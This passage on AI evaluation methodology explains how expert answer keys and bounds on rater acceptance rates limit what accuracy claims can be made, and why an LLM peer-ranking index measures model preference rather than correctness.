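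Several experts can also answer the questions separately before they see the systems' answers. The answers they agree on give the evaluator an approximate answer key. Disagreements are worth reporting, because they may mean that a question has several good answers. For some questions, such as forecasts, the evaluator can wait until the facts are known.

Without any of these, the share of answers that raters accept is consistent with a wide range of accuracies. Suppose raters accept 95% of right answers and 80% of all answers. The true accuracy is 80% if they accept 20% of wrong answers, but only 62.5% if they accept 55% of them. An evaluator can publish that range and state how much the false acceptance rates would have to differ to reverse the ranking.

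Agreement between judges doesn't replace an answer key. Khan had five models rank each other's anonymous answers to 25 questions and averaged the results into a "Relative Intelligence Index", on which Claude came first with 3.49 and Mistral last with 2.33. Despite the index's name, Khan says it measures which answers the models prefer, not which are correct. The models also ranked their own answers, so self-preference may have affected the scores. The published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 25 questions. With such data, an evaluator can report that judges preferred one system's answers under certain conditions, but not that the system is more capable.
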